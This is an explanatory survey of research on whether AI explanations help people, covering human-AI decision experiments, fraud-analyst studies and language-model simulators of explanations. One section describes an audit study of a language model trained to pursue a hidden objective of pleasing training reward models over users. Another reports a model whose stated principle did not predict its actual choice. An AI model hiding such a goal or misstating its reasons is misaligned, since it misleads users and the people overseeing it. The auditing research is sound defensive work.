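*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures the readability of reasoning text without timing any readers. It scores text by length, repetition and changes of direction, and by whether a weaker model can continue the reasoning from a partial version. Length is a reasonable measure, since longer rules slowed people down in the alien experiments. But in those experiments one new concept added as much time as five or six extra lines, so a short text that introduces several unfamiliar ideas could score well on length and still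 be slow to read.

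## Task completion: decisions, model choice and finding faults

Task completion studies directly test whether an explanation helps people do a task from their work, such as stopping a fraudulent payment or choosing the better of two models. An explanation can be quick to read and accurate about the model without helping in this way.

### The person, the model and the pair

In many of these studies, a person makes decisions with a model's advice. Such studies need to score the person alone, the model alone, and the two together. Suppose a clerk judges whether each of 100 past loan applicants, whose outcomes the bank already knows, repaid. A model that predicts repayment gets 80 right. The table splits the invented results by whether the model was right.

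| | Model right (80 applicants) | Model wrong (20 applicants) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Clerk alone | 55 | 10 | 65 |
| Clerk with the model | 68 | 6 | 74 |

With advice, the clerk gets nine more applicants right than she does alone, but six fewer than the model. If accuracy were all that mattered, the bank should leave the decision to the model. For the pair to win, the clerk has to correct more of the model's mistakes than she adds:

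pair − model = mistakes corrected − correct outputs overruled = 6 − 12 = −6

Accepting a wrong output is overreliance. The clerk accepts 14 of the model's 20 wrong outputs, including at least four for applicants she had judged correctly without help. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, also uses the term for delegating a decision that people should not leave to the system. Overruling a correct output is underreliance.

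A study that compares people using a model only with people working alone can report a success even when the model does better by itself. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight earlier studies that had reported gains from explanations. In every one, people with the model did better than people alone, and the model alone did better still. In one of the eight, the experiment on New York apartment prices, people alone were wrong by $331,000 on average, people with the model by $232,000, and the model alone by $200,000.

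### When people and model are equally good

Bansal and colleagues suspected that the earlier models had been too accurate for people to add anything, so they chose items on which the model was about as accurate as the participants. The model was right on 84% of the beer and book reviews, which participants labelled as positive or negative, and on 65% of a set of questions from the American law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and about 100 in each condition completed each task. Participants earned a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, which they could not do by always agreeing with the model.

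One group worked alone, another saw the model's answer and its confidence, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases. Some groups saw evidence only for the model's answer, and others also saw evidence for its second choice. An adaptive version added evidence for the second choice only when the model's confidence was low.

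On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and this combination also beat both people alone and the model alone on the other two tasks. Adding an explanation of the model's answer gave 88%. Explanations, including those a researcher wrote by hand, did not significantly improve accuracy on any task compared with showing only the answer and confidence.

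The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's answer tended to help people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The law questions show why. No automatic method could explain them well, so the researchers took explanations of the correct answers from a preparation book and wrote arguments for the other choices. When the model was wrong, participants read a competent argument for a wrong answer. These explanations were plausible but did not describe how the model had reached its output, so they could not have exposed a flaw in that process.

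The evidence of overreliance comes from many people but few model mistakes. The model was wrong on eight of the 50 beer reviews and seven of the 20 law questions, and every participant saw the same mistakes. Different mistakes might have given a different result. With the book reviews, for example, explaining the model's answer raised accuracy on its mistakes by 5% over showing confidence alone. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught participants to rely on the model less.

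Participants liked the explanations more than their results justified. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw adaptive, hand-written explanations said the model's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

### How explanations affect overreliance

Later studies differ on whether explanations generally cause overreliance. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, an overview, reports that richer explanations can increase trust and overreliance even when they are incorrect. An explanation condenses a case into a few points, and people may then look mainly for evidence that fits the model's account. In contrast, *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, an experiment on choosing job candidates, found that heat maps, which colour the parts of the input that mattered most, increased people's reliance only on correct advice and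 did not improve their performance.

Other information about the model's output can have the same drawback. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from a system that answered yes or no. Also showing them how similar the system rated the two faces made them rely on the system more but did not help them catch its errors. People working with the system did not outperform the system alone.

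Vasconcelos and colleagues explain such differences by the effort checking takes and the reward it brings. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) summarises their five studies, in which explanations reduced overreliance when they were easy to understand, and people engaged with them more when they were paid for good performance. Bansal and colleagues paid bonuses and still found no benefit, so a reward is not enough. One reason may be that people took only about 17 seconds to judge a beer review, and an explanation can't save much effort when they can read the whole text almost as quickly as the highlights.

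Another remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the model's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* says that it can reduce overreliance. The apartment experiment in which people named a price first fits this idea.

### Combining the experiments

Experiments differ so much that researchers have pooled them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the model alone and the two together. The paper expresses each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

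The pair did better than the person alone by 0.64 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), a medium to large effect. It did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (interval −0.39 to −0.07). Using the better of two measured scores slightly inflates the baseline, because the higher score is partly due to luck, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

When people were better than the model, the pair beat people alone by 0.46, but when the model was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from one research team, which used the same interface on two tasks, with a model that was 73% accurate on both. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair 69%, below the model. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good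 at judging when to trust their own opinion over the model's.

Neither explanations nor showing the model's confidence made a significant difference to how well the person and model did together. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to put less effort into both. That advice goes further than the evidence supports, because experiments with and without explanations also differed in their participants, tasks and models, which could hide a modest effect. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on the type of AI, but had too few studies to test this.

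Their update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and includes 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The pair again did better than the person alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the person or the model alone, by 0.35. This time, systems that provided an explanation were associated with a larger gain over the person alone (p = 0.002). That association doesn't show whether the pair did better than the model alone. Only 171 of the comparisons came from experiments that also tested the model alone.

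The finding on explanations is also exploratory, because experiments that offer explanations may share other features that help. AI agents found the papers, judged them and extracted the figures. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each step. They call this a sanity check and ask for larger independent audits.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compared explanations with each of the two baselines separately. People with an explained model did better than people with no support, but explanations added little beyond the model's output. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small advantage may be overestimated. The positive association in *AutoAnalysis* and the lack of benefit in Bansal and colleagues' experiment are therefore compatible, because they concern different questions.

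### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Most participants in these experiments were not doing their own jobs, but Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts who review purchases for an online retailer. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and retailer but a more realistic design. They argue that hardly anyone has to predict a model's output at work, so success at that proxy task cannot establish that explanations are useful.

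The retailer's system scores every purchase for fraud risk. It approves low-risk purchases, declines high-risk ones, and sends most of those in between to the analysts. In the first stage of both experiments, analysts saw only the details of a purchase. The second stage added the model's score, and the third added an explanation listing six features that had affected the score. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP, or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

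| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
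| Score and random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

In the first experiment, the model's score made analysts faster but cut their accuracy from 62% to 51%, about chance level. The drop was significant only at a lenient threshold (p = 0.08). Explanations appeared to recover much of the lost accuracy, but the recovery was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists it among the highlights, and Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant.

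In the second experiment, the score raised accuracy. None of the explanations significantly improved any measure of correct decisions over the score alone, and they slowed analysts by 6 to 16 seconds on average. The analysts nonetheless felt better informed, and were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone.

Amarasinghe and colleagues changed five things that could matter to the result:

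- **The share of fraud.** The first experiment used equal numbers of honest and fraudulent purchases. The second kept the real share among reviewed purchases, 15%.
- **The measure of success.** Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, so the second experiment counted lost revenue.
- **The options.** Analysts could now pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they do at work.
- **Placebo explanations.** Some listed randomly chosen features, and others listed features that could not matter, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.
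- **The sample.** Each condition had 500 purchases, up from 200 or 300.

The share of fraud affects both how to interpret accuracy and which condition appears best. In the second experiment, an analyst who approved everything would have been right about 85% of the time, better than any condition in the table. With only the score, analysts caught 49.3% of frauds and blocked 12% of honest purchases. With LIME, they caught 38.7% and blocked 8%. At the real share of fraud, LIME is a point or two ahead on accuracy because most purchases are honest. If half the purchases had been fraudulent, the same decisions would have put the score alone ahead, with about 69% accuracy against 65% for LIME. Neither gap is significant.

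The second experiment's measure of success avoids this problem by pricing each mistake:

revenue lost = cost of all mistakes / revenue from approving every honest purchase

The researchers estimate that an honest $100 purchase is worth $400 to the retailer, including future purchases. They estimate that blocking it costs $80 on average, since the customer may pay another way or come back, and that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300. Suppose eight of ten $100 purchases are honest. An analyst whose only errors are blocking two honest purchases is 80% accurate, and so is one whose only errors are approving the two frauds. The first loses $160 of a possible $3,200 in revenue (5%), while the second loses $600 (about 19%).

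By this measure, even the model's score did not significantly help. It raised accuracy by nearly six points, but almost entirely because analysts blocked fewer honest purchases, which is the less costly mistake. Its clear benefit was speed, but part of that depends on an assumption. The researchers added 600 seconds for each purchase sent to a senior colleague, and the score cut the share of such purchases from 5.9% to 2.2%. If the reported times include this addition, as the paper implies, sending fewer purchases to senior colleagues accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

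Analysts did about as well with placebo explanations that showed random features as with real explanations, so there was no sign that the content of the real ones had helped. The analysts rated the information much lower when the features were random or irrelevant, but their decisions did not reflect this difference.

The two experiments agree more than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest, because neither found a significant gain from adding explanations to the score. But the score itself lowered accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2022. The different fraud rates can't explain this reversal arithmetically, because the score would still have raised accuracy in the second experiment if half the purchases had been fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had come to expect little fraud, so a sample that was half fraud may have misled them. The face-matching study also found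 that people's answers became biased when mismatches were rarer. However, the researchers changed other things between the two fraud experiments too, so no comparison isolates the effect of the fraud rate.

Both experiments also have only three analysts, who went through the stages in the same order. Practice could explain some of the speed gain between the first and second stages. In the later experiment, the SHAP explanations came first and the placebos last, so the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the placebos. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) avoids comparing different cases by revealing the prediction and the explanation in stages within the same decision.

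### Choosing between two models

Developers also use explanations to decide which model to release. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked people with machine learning experience to decide which of two models to release. Both were supposed to detect buses and trains in photographs. The researchers had trained one on correct labels and the other on photographs in which cars, vans and trucks were labelled as buses and trains instead, so it mostly detected cars.

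Participants studied 32 examples with each model's output and confidence. They then judged which model was more likely to be right on each of 12 photographs, and which one a company should use at a station. In a second task, a form of counterfactual simulation, they predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change one model's output. This task was presented as a developer's question about dirty or worn cameras.

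The explanations were heat maps from two common methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM, and from an artificial "oracle" that followed simple rules so that its highlighting would nearly give away the answer. Some participants saw the maps only while studying the examples, and others also saw them during the test.

| Explanation | Choosing a model: maps in study only | Choosing a model: maps throughout | Blurring: maps in study only | Blurring: maps throughout |
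|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 67.8% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM | 68.6% | 66.7% | 63.1% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% | 54.2% | 68.1% |

After the researchers corrected for six comparisons in each task, no result differed significantly from the condition without explanations. But the study was very small, as the percentages it reports imply about six people in each condition. Im and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have detected very small improvements, but they could have missed fairly large ones too. SmoothGrad's score for choosing a model was 31 points lower when people saw the maps throughout than when they saw them only while studying. With so few people, this could be chance, or the maps could have distracted people from what they had learned.

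Participants' written comments about the models are more informative than their scores. When asked how the two models differed, 42% of participants with the oracle mentioned that one model mistook cars for the target, compared with 17% of those without explanations. However, the oracle group was not significantly better at choosing the right model. In the blurring task, the explanations seem to have obscured a simple pattern. Five of the six people without explanations noticed that photographs the model had labelled as containing no bus or train kept that label after blurring. Only one in eight people with heat maps from the real methods noticed this. One participant with GradCAM decided that the model looked for streaks of similar colour.

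### Finding a fault nobody has mentioned

Explanations are often recommended for finding spurious cues, which are features that predict the right label in the training data but have no real connection with it. For example, a model for detecting hip fractures relied on which scanner had taken the image. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations reveal such cues to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

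They planted the cues, so they knew which models were faulty. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the X-rays of all the youngest patients in a training set. They then added the cue to images that the trained model had not placed in the linked class, and counted how often its output switched to that class. They labelled a model faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal only if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

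The explanations caused some of the trouble. Heat maps for a faulty model highlighted a visible tag, but heat maps for a normal model, which did not rely on the tag, tended to highlight it too. A background blur, which has no clear outline, was hard to detect even for someone testing for it. When the images contained no tag, as they might in a developer's own checks, the heat maps did not reveal that the model relied on one.

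Adebayo and colleagues then gave models that classified dog breeds to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend each model for use. The study varied both the model and whether the researchers had warned participants about possible spurious cues. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a user-defined concept, and influence functions, which find the training images that mattered most. The table gives the median ratings.

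| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model, giving it a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for an unknown cue. The ratings support a slightly milder conclusion. Without a warning, people rated the faulty model 3 with an explanation and 4 without one, a significant difference for all three methods. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model's rating stayed at 4, so these explanations may have raised some suspicion of the faulty model specifically. With influence functions, the normal model's rating also fell to 3, which suggests that they only made people warier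 in general.

A neutral rating of 3, though, would not prevent the release of a faulty model or show a developer what to fix. TCAV's success is also limited because the user has to think of a concept before testing it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a measure for comparing all kinds of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues that some may be effective.

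### Reading a null result

When explanations fail to help people, the cause may be the explanation, the interface or the task, and researchers cannot tell which from a single comparison with a control group. They can test whether the explanation is responsible by replacing it with one they know to be informative, as Im and colleagues did with their oracle. Participants interpreted even the oracle's simple rules in widely different ways, so replacing SmoothGrad with a more accurate heat map would probably not have been enough to help them.

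The fraud experiments suggest that poor content can matter too. Jesus and colleagues counted how many of the model's 111 features each method used. LIME used only 34, and one of these appeared in almost 90% of its explanations. An analyst who reads nearly the same list for each purchase learns little about that purchase. Explanations from SHAP and TreeInterpreter varied much more, using 89 and 107 features, but these methods did no better in the second experiment.

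In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts blamed the way the explanations were presented. They told Amarasinghe and colleagues that the explanations had drawn their attention to relevant details but added another panel to read. They thought that rearranging the screen around the important details would save more time, and they wanted to know how the highlighted features had related to past decisions. Nobody has shown that these changes would work. The experiment did not test them, so its result applies to lists of features in a separate panel.

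On some tasks, an explanation has nothing to add. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the fraud model picked up the same signals as the analysts. If so, even a perfect explanation of its reasoning would have given them no new information. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by comparing their model's mistakes with those of people working alone. On the beer reviews and law questions, the model got many items right that people found hard, so its advice could help. On the book reviews, it got few of the hard items right, and the gain from advice was only about 2%.

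### Auditing a language model for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave people a much more open-ended task. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever the automated scoring systems used in training would rate highly, even when this did not serve the user. To complete the task, four teams who had not been told the objective had to identify it by investigating the model. The researchers could therefore judge the teams' reports against a known answer, as with Adebayo and colleagues' planted cues.

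The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find it. The successful teams used several techniques, including searching the training data, testing the model's behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can try to label.

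This is strong evidence that people can find a hidden objective in a language model when they have enough access, but weaker evidence about which kinds of access they need. The unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't separate the value of looking inside the network from the value of reading what it learned from. Teams with only the weights and teams with only the data would have helped to separate them. With only four teams, the result could also be due to luck. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access.

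The game also had only one model, which had a hidden objective. Adebayo and colleagues asked people to judge normal models too, which showed that influence functions lowered ratings for all models. Audits by people or, as in later versions of the game, by automated agents also need to include normal models, because otherwise a team that always reported a hidden objective would always be right.

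## Language models in place of human participants

Almost all the experiments described so far needed human participants, who take time to recruit, expect payment and tire after a few dozen questions. Hase and Bansal had only about four people for each combination of explanation method and data. Comparing ten methods on ten datasets with four people per combination would take 400 people, and each new method would require another study. Researchers therefore often replace the participants with a simulator, a program that reads the material a participant would read and predicts the model's outputs.

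In recent studies the simulator is usually a language model, which costs very little. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested explanations in 24,560 experimental settings with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for about $7. The results may not apply to people, because a language model and a person may learn different things from the same explanation.

### How a simulated test runs

A counterfactual simulation test on the loan model would go as follows:

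1. The researcher gives the model applicant A, whom it refuses, and obtains an explanation of that output.
2. The researcher gives the model a related case, applicant C, and keeps the output hidden from the simulator.
3. The simulator receives A's details, the refusal and C's details, and predicts the output for C.
4. In a separate prompt, the simulator receives the same information plus the explanation, and predicts again.
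5. After hundreds or thousands of such pairs, the researcher calculates the simulation gain from the two sets of predictions.

In forward simulation, the prompt contains example inputs with the studied model's outputs, with or without explanations, followed by new inputs for which the language model predicts that model's outputs.

People in Hase and Bansal's study predicted the same inputs twice and may have improved through practice. A language model used as a simulator avoids this problem because it starts each prompt with no memory of the last one, so it can answer the same item with and without the explanation. But 7,000 predictions from one simulator are like 7,000 answers from one participant. A confidence interval around them shows how much the result varies between questions, but not how much it would vary between readers. Several recent studies use more than one simulator for this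 reason, although language models trained on similar text may share the same blind spots.

### Trained simulators and label leakage

Early simulators were models that researchers trained for the test. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used them to evaluate explanations that models write in ordinary language. Such explanations often give the answer away, a problem called label leakage. For example, if a language model that decides on loans writes, "This applicant is a safe borrower who should get the money," a simulator can predict "approve" without learning anything about debt ratios or late payments.

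To control for it, Hase and colleagues also show the simulator each explanation without the input. If the simulator can predict the model's output from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. They then calculate the gain separately for the two groups and give each group equal weight:

leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ × (gain on items with leaking explanations + gain on items with non-leaking explanations)

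Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. On those 80 items, the explanation raises accuracy from 60% to 95%, a gain of 35 points. On the other 20, accuracy falls from 50% to 45%, a loss of 5 points. The plain simulation gain over all 100 items is 27 points. The adjusted score weights the two groups equally, giving (35 − 5) / 2 = 15 points, so a model can't raise it just by leaking more often.

When there are two possible outputs, the adjustment puts some non-leaking explanations in the leaking group, because a simulator that learns nothing from an explanation still guesses right about half the time. Weighting the groups equally also makes the result noisy when one group is small. In the example, each of the 20 non-leaking items counts four times as much as each leaking one. Hase and colleagues also used the idea in training, rewarding a model for explanations that helped a simulator and penalising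 leakage.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared a simulator trained with explanations to one trained without them. Their explanations were words or phrases from the input, and they set leakage aside because such explanations add no information to the input. The choice of words can still reveal the model's output. If a method highlights only "sucks" in a mixed film review, a simulator can guess that the output was negative.

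Chen, Johnson and colleagues, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), proposed simulated evaluations, or SimEvals, to help researchers choose which explanations to test on people. The researcher trains a small machine-learning model, called an agent, on examples that pair what a participant would see with the right answer, then tests it on new questions. If the agent can't learn the task from an explanation, the explanation probably lacks the information people would need.

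One study compared agents with people on three tasks: predicting a model's output, judging whether the output would rise if one input rose, and detecting that someone had filled gaps in the training data with an average value. One of the explanations, GAM, plots each input's effect on the output as a separate curve.

| Task | Information given | Agent correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
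| | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Effect of raising an input | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect filled-in data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

On each task, the explanations that clearly helped the agent also helped people most, which supports using agents to discard unpromising explanations before a human study. Smaller differences did not carry over to people. For example, on the second task the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, but people did seven points worse. The agents were also far more accurate than people, so their scores show how much information an explanation contains but overstate how much a person will get from it. Chen and colleagues intended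 SimEvals to inform user studies, not replace them.

The human and agent scores on the first task are only loosely comparable. The human scores come from Hase and Bansal, who never showed people the explanation of the output they had to predict, whereas the agent received it. LIME's weights approximate the model's output, so an agent can learn to infer the answer from them, and with 100 training examples the agent scored 100%.

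The next step was to use a general-purpose language model as the simulator, with no training for the test. *ALMANACS* (2023), an automated benchmark, does this. It tested four ways of explaining two language models, including asking the model for its reasons and showing which words had the most influence. Averaged over all topics, the simulator did no better with any of the four than with no explanation. The two models were small even then and are now old, so the result is weak evidence about explanations from current models.

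### Ranking explanations with ConSim

*ConSim* applies the method to concept-based explanations, which describe a model's internal activity in terms of ideas such as "dentistry" instead of scoring single words. An algorithm finds recurring patterns in the network's activity, and a second step labels each one, for example with the five words that activate it most strongly.

A ConSim test has three phases. In the initial phase, the simulator reads a description of the task and, in some conditions, a summary of the concepts that matter for each class. In the learning phase, it reads examples with the model's outputs, sometimes with the concepts that mattered for each example. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the model's outputs on new texts without any explanation, because an explanation could leak the answer.

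One of the tasks was to infer a person's profession from a short biography. The simulator, GPT-4o-mini, can do this about as well as a model trained for it. When the prompt contained the real names of the professions, explanations made no detectable difference to its predictions. The researchers concluded that it was taking a shortcut and ignoring the concepts, so they replaced the names with neutral labels, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon". The simulator then had to work out what each label meant from the examples and explanations, and the explanations clearly improved its predictions.

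The researchers ranked each method by how many others it beat. One method beat another if it did at least as well in most experimental settings, counting ties as half. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks the network's activity into parts that can only add together, came first. Sparse autoencoders and a third method shared second place. Two older statistical techniques ranked below having no explanation. Non-negative matrix factorisation also came first with both versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 that the researchers ran on some of the same settings.

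These votes show which method wins more often but not by how much, so the researchers also reported average differences in accuracy. The agreement between simulators suggests that the ranking is stable, but it is not evidence about people. *ConSim* cites earlier work in which simulators and human studies tended to lead to the same conclusions, and acknowledges that there is no proof that human participants would produce the same ranking.

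### How much models' own explanations help

ConSim's explanations came from outside the model. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations that language models write about their own answers. Simulation gains are hard to compare between models because some models are easier to predict than others. If a simulator already predicts a model correctly 95% of the time, no explanation can add more than 5 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible and call the result normalised simulatability gain:

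normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, the normalised gain is 0.08 / 0.30 ≈ 0.27, meaning the explanations removed about 27% of the simulator's errors. The same 8-point rise from a baseline of 0.90 would give 0.80. A score of 0 means the explanations made no difference on average, and a negative score means they made predictions worse. The measure is unstable at high baselines. At a baseline of 0.95, one extra correct prediction in a hundred raises the normalised gain by 0.20, so reports should include the plain gain as well.

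The study covered 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each answered yes-or-no questions based on seven well-known datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. For the follow-up questions, Mayne and colleagues chose other records from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. They avoided having a language model edit the records because that can produce incoherent cases, such as medically impossible patients. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs, and five language models acted as simulators.

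The explanations helped simulators predict each of the 18 models. Averaged over the five simulators, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. Results differed more by subject than by model. The normalised gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset and 6.0% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

A normalised gain of 100% is usually impossible, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated the limit for two models by asking them each question many times and calculating the score of a simulator that always predicted the most common answer. The limit was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations reached 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, whose explanations reached 34.9%. Inconsistent answers therefore explain about a third of the shortfall from 100% for Qwen and about a seventh for Gemma.

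In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. The smallest models had the highest rates, while the leading models were mostly between 6% and 9%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A person who relied on the stated principle would have confidently predicted the wrong choice, and the average gain does not show this.

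Mayne and colleagues also tested whether simulators benefit from any sensible explanation, whichever model wrote it. They grouped the models into five families, such as Gemma 3 and GPT-5, and replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Normalised gains were 28.0% to 33.2% with the replacements and 30.2% to 35.9% with the models' own explanations, which were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They conclude that a model has some knowledge of itself that an outside model lacks.

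The advantage is statistically clear but small. About nine tenths of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation, so most of it must come from something the models share, such as similar ideas about which symptoms suggest heart disease. A cardiologist would already know these and might gain much less than the simulators did. The five simulators were also weaker than the best models available, and Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger one might get more from the explanations or need them less. Mayne and colleagues also treat normalised gain as a measure of faithfulness, which is a separate and disputed claim.

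### Feature attributions and written reasons

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compares the reasons that models write for their answers with feature attributions that the researchers turned into sentences. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the model's first answer. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions. The table gives the gain in accuracy from the explanations in percentage points, counting a prediction as right only if it matched the model's answer exactly.

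| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Influential sentence and words, quoted | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential words, quoted | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

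Step-by-step reasoning helped the simulator far more than a justification written afterwards. In 2023, Chen, Zhong and colleagues found little difference between the two, but they had no baseline without explanations, and their questions did not come with a passage to read. The fluent rewriting did worse than the fixed template it replaced. Hong and Roth infer that fluency does not make an explanation useful for prediction. But the rewriter had to compress everything into one short sentence, so it may have dropped useful text.

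The large gains from step-by-step reasoning should be interpreted cautiously, because the reasoning can contain the answer to the second question. In one example, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. After reading in the model's reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, the simulator correctly switched from predicting a date to predicting that the model would give no answer. The simulator had learned about the passage but perhaps little about the model. A test with swapped explanations supports this interpretation. Llama's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers.

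Hong and Roth checked the result in two other ways. They first used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as a second simulator for Llama's explanations, and it also gained most from step-by-step reasoning, by 17.9 points. They then trained small "student" models to imitate the original models, with or without their explanations. Step-by-step reasoning again helped most consistently, but the results for quoted attributions agreed poorly or even conflicted between the simulators and the students. The ranking of explanation methods therefore depends partly on whether the simulator reads an explanation when predicting or learns from it during training.

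### Explaining behaviour found in real conversations

Mayne and colleagues relied on tidy datasets, and Hong and Roth on short passages. In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested explanations of odd things that models do in real use. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with a chatbot, 30 times each.
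2. **Screen.** A stronger model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** An AI agent proposes causes and tests them in 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. **Verify.** A separate model judges how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

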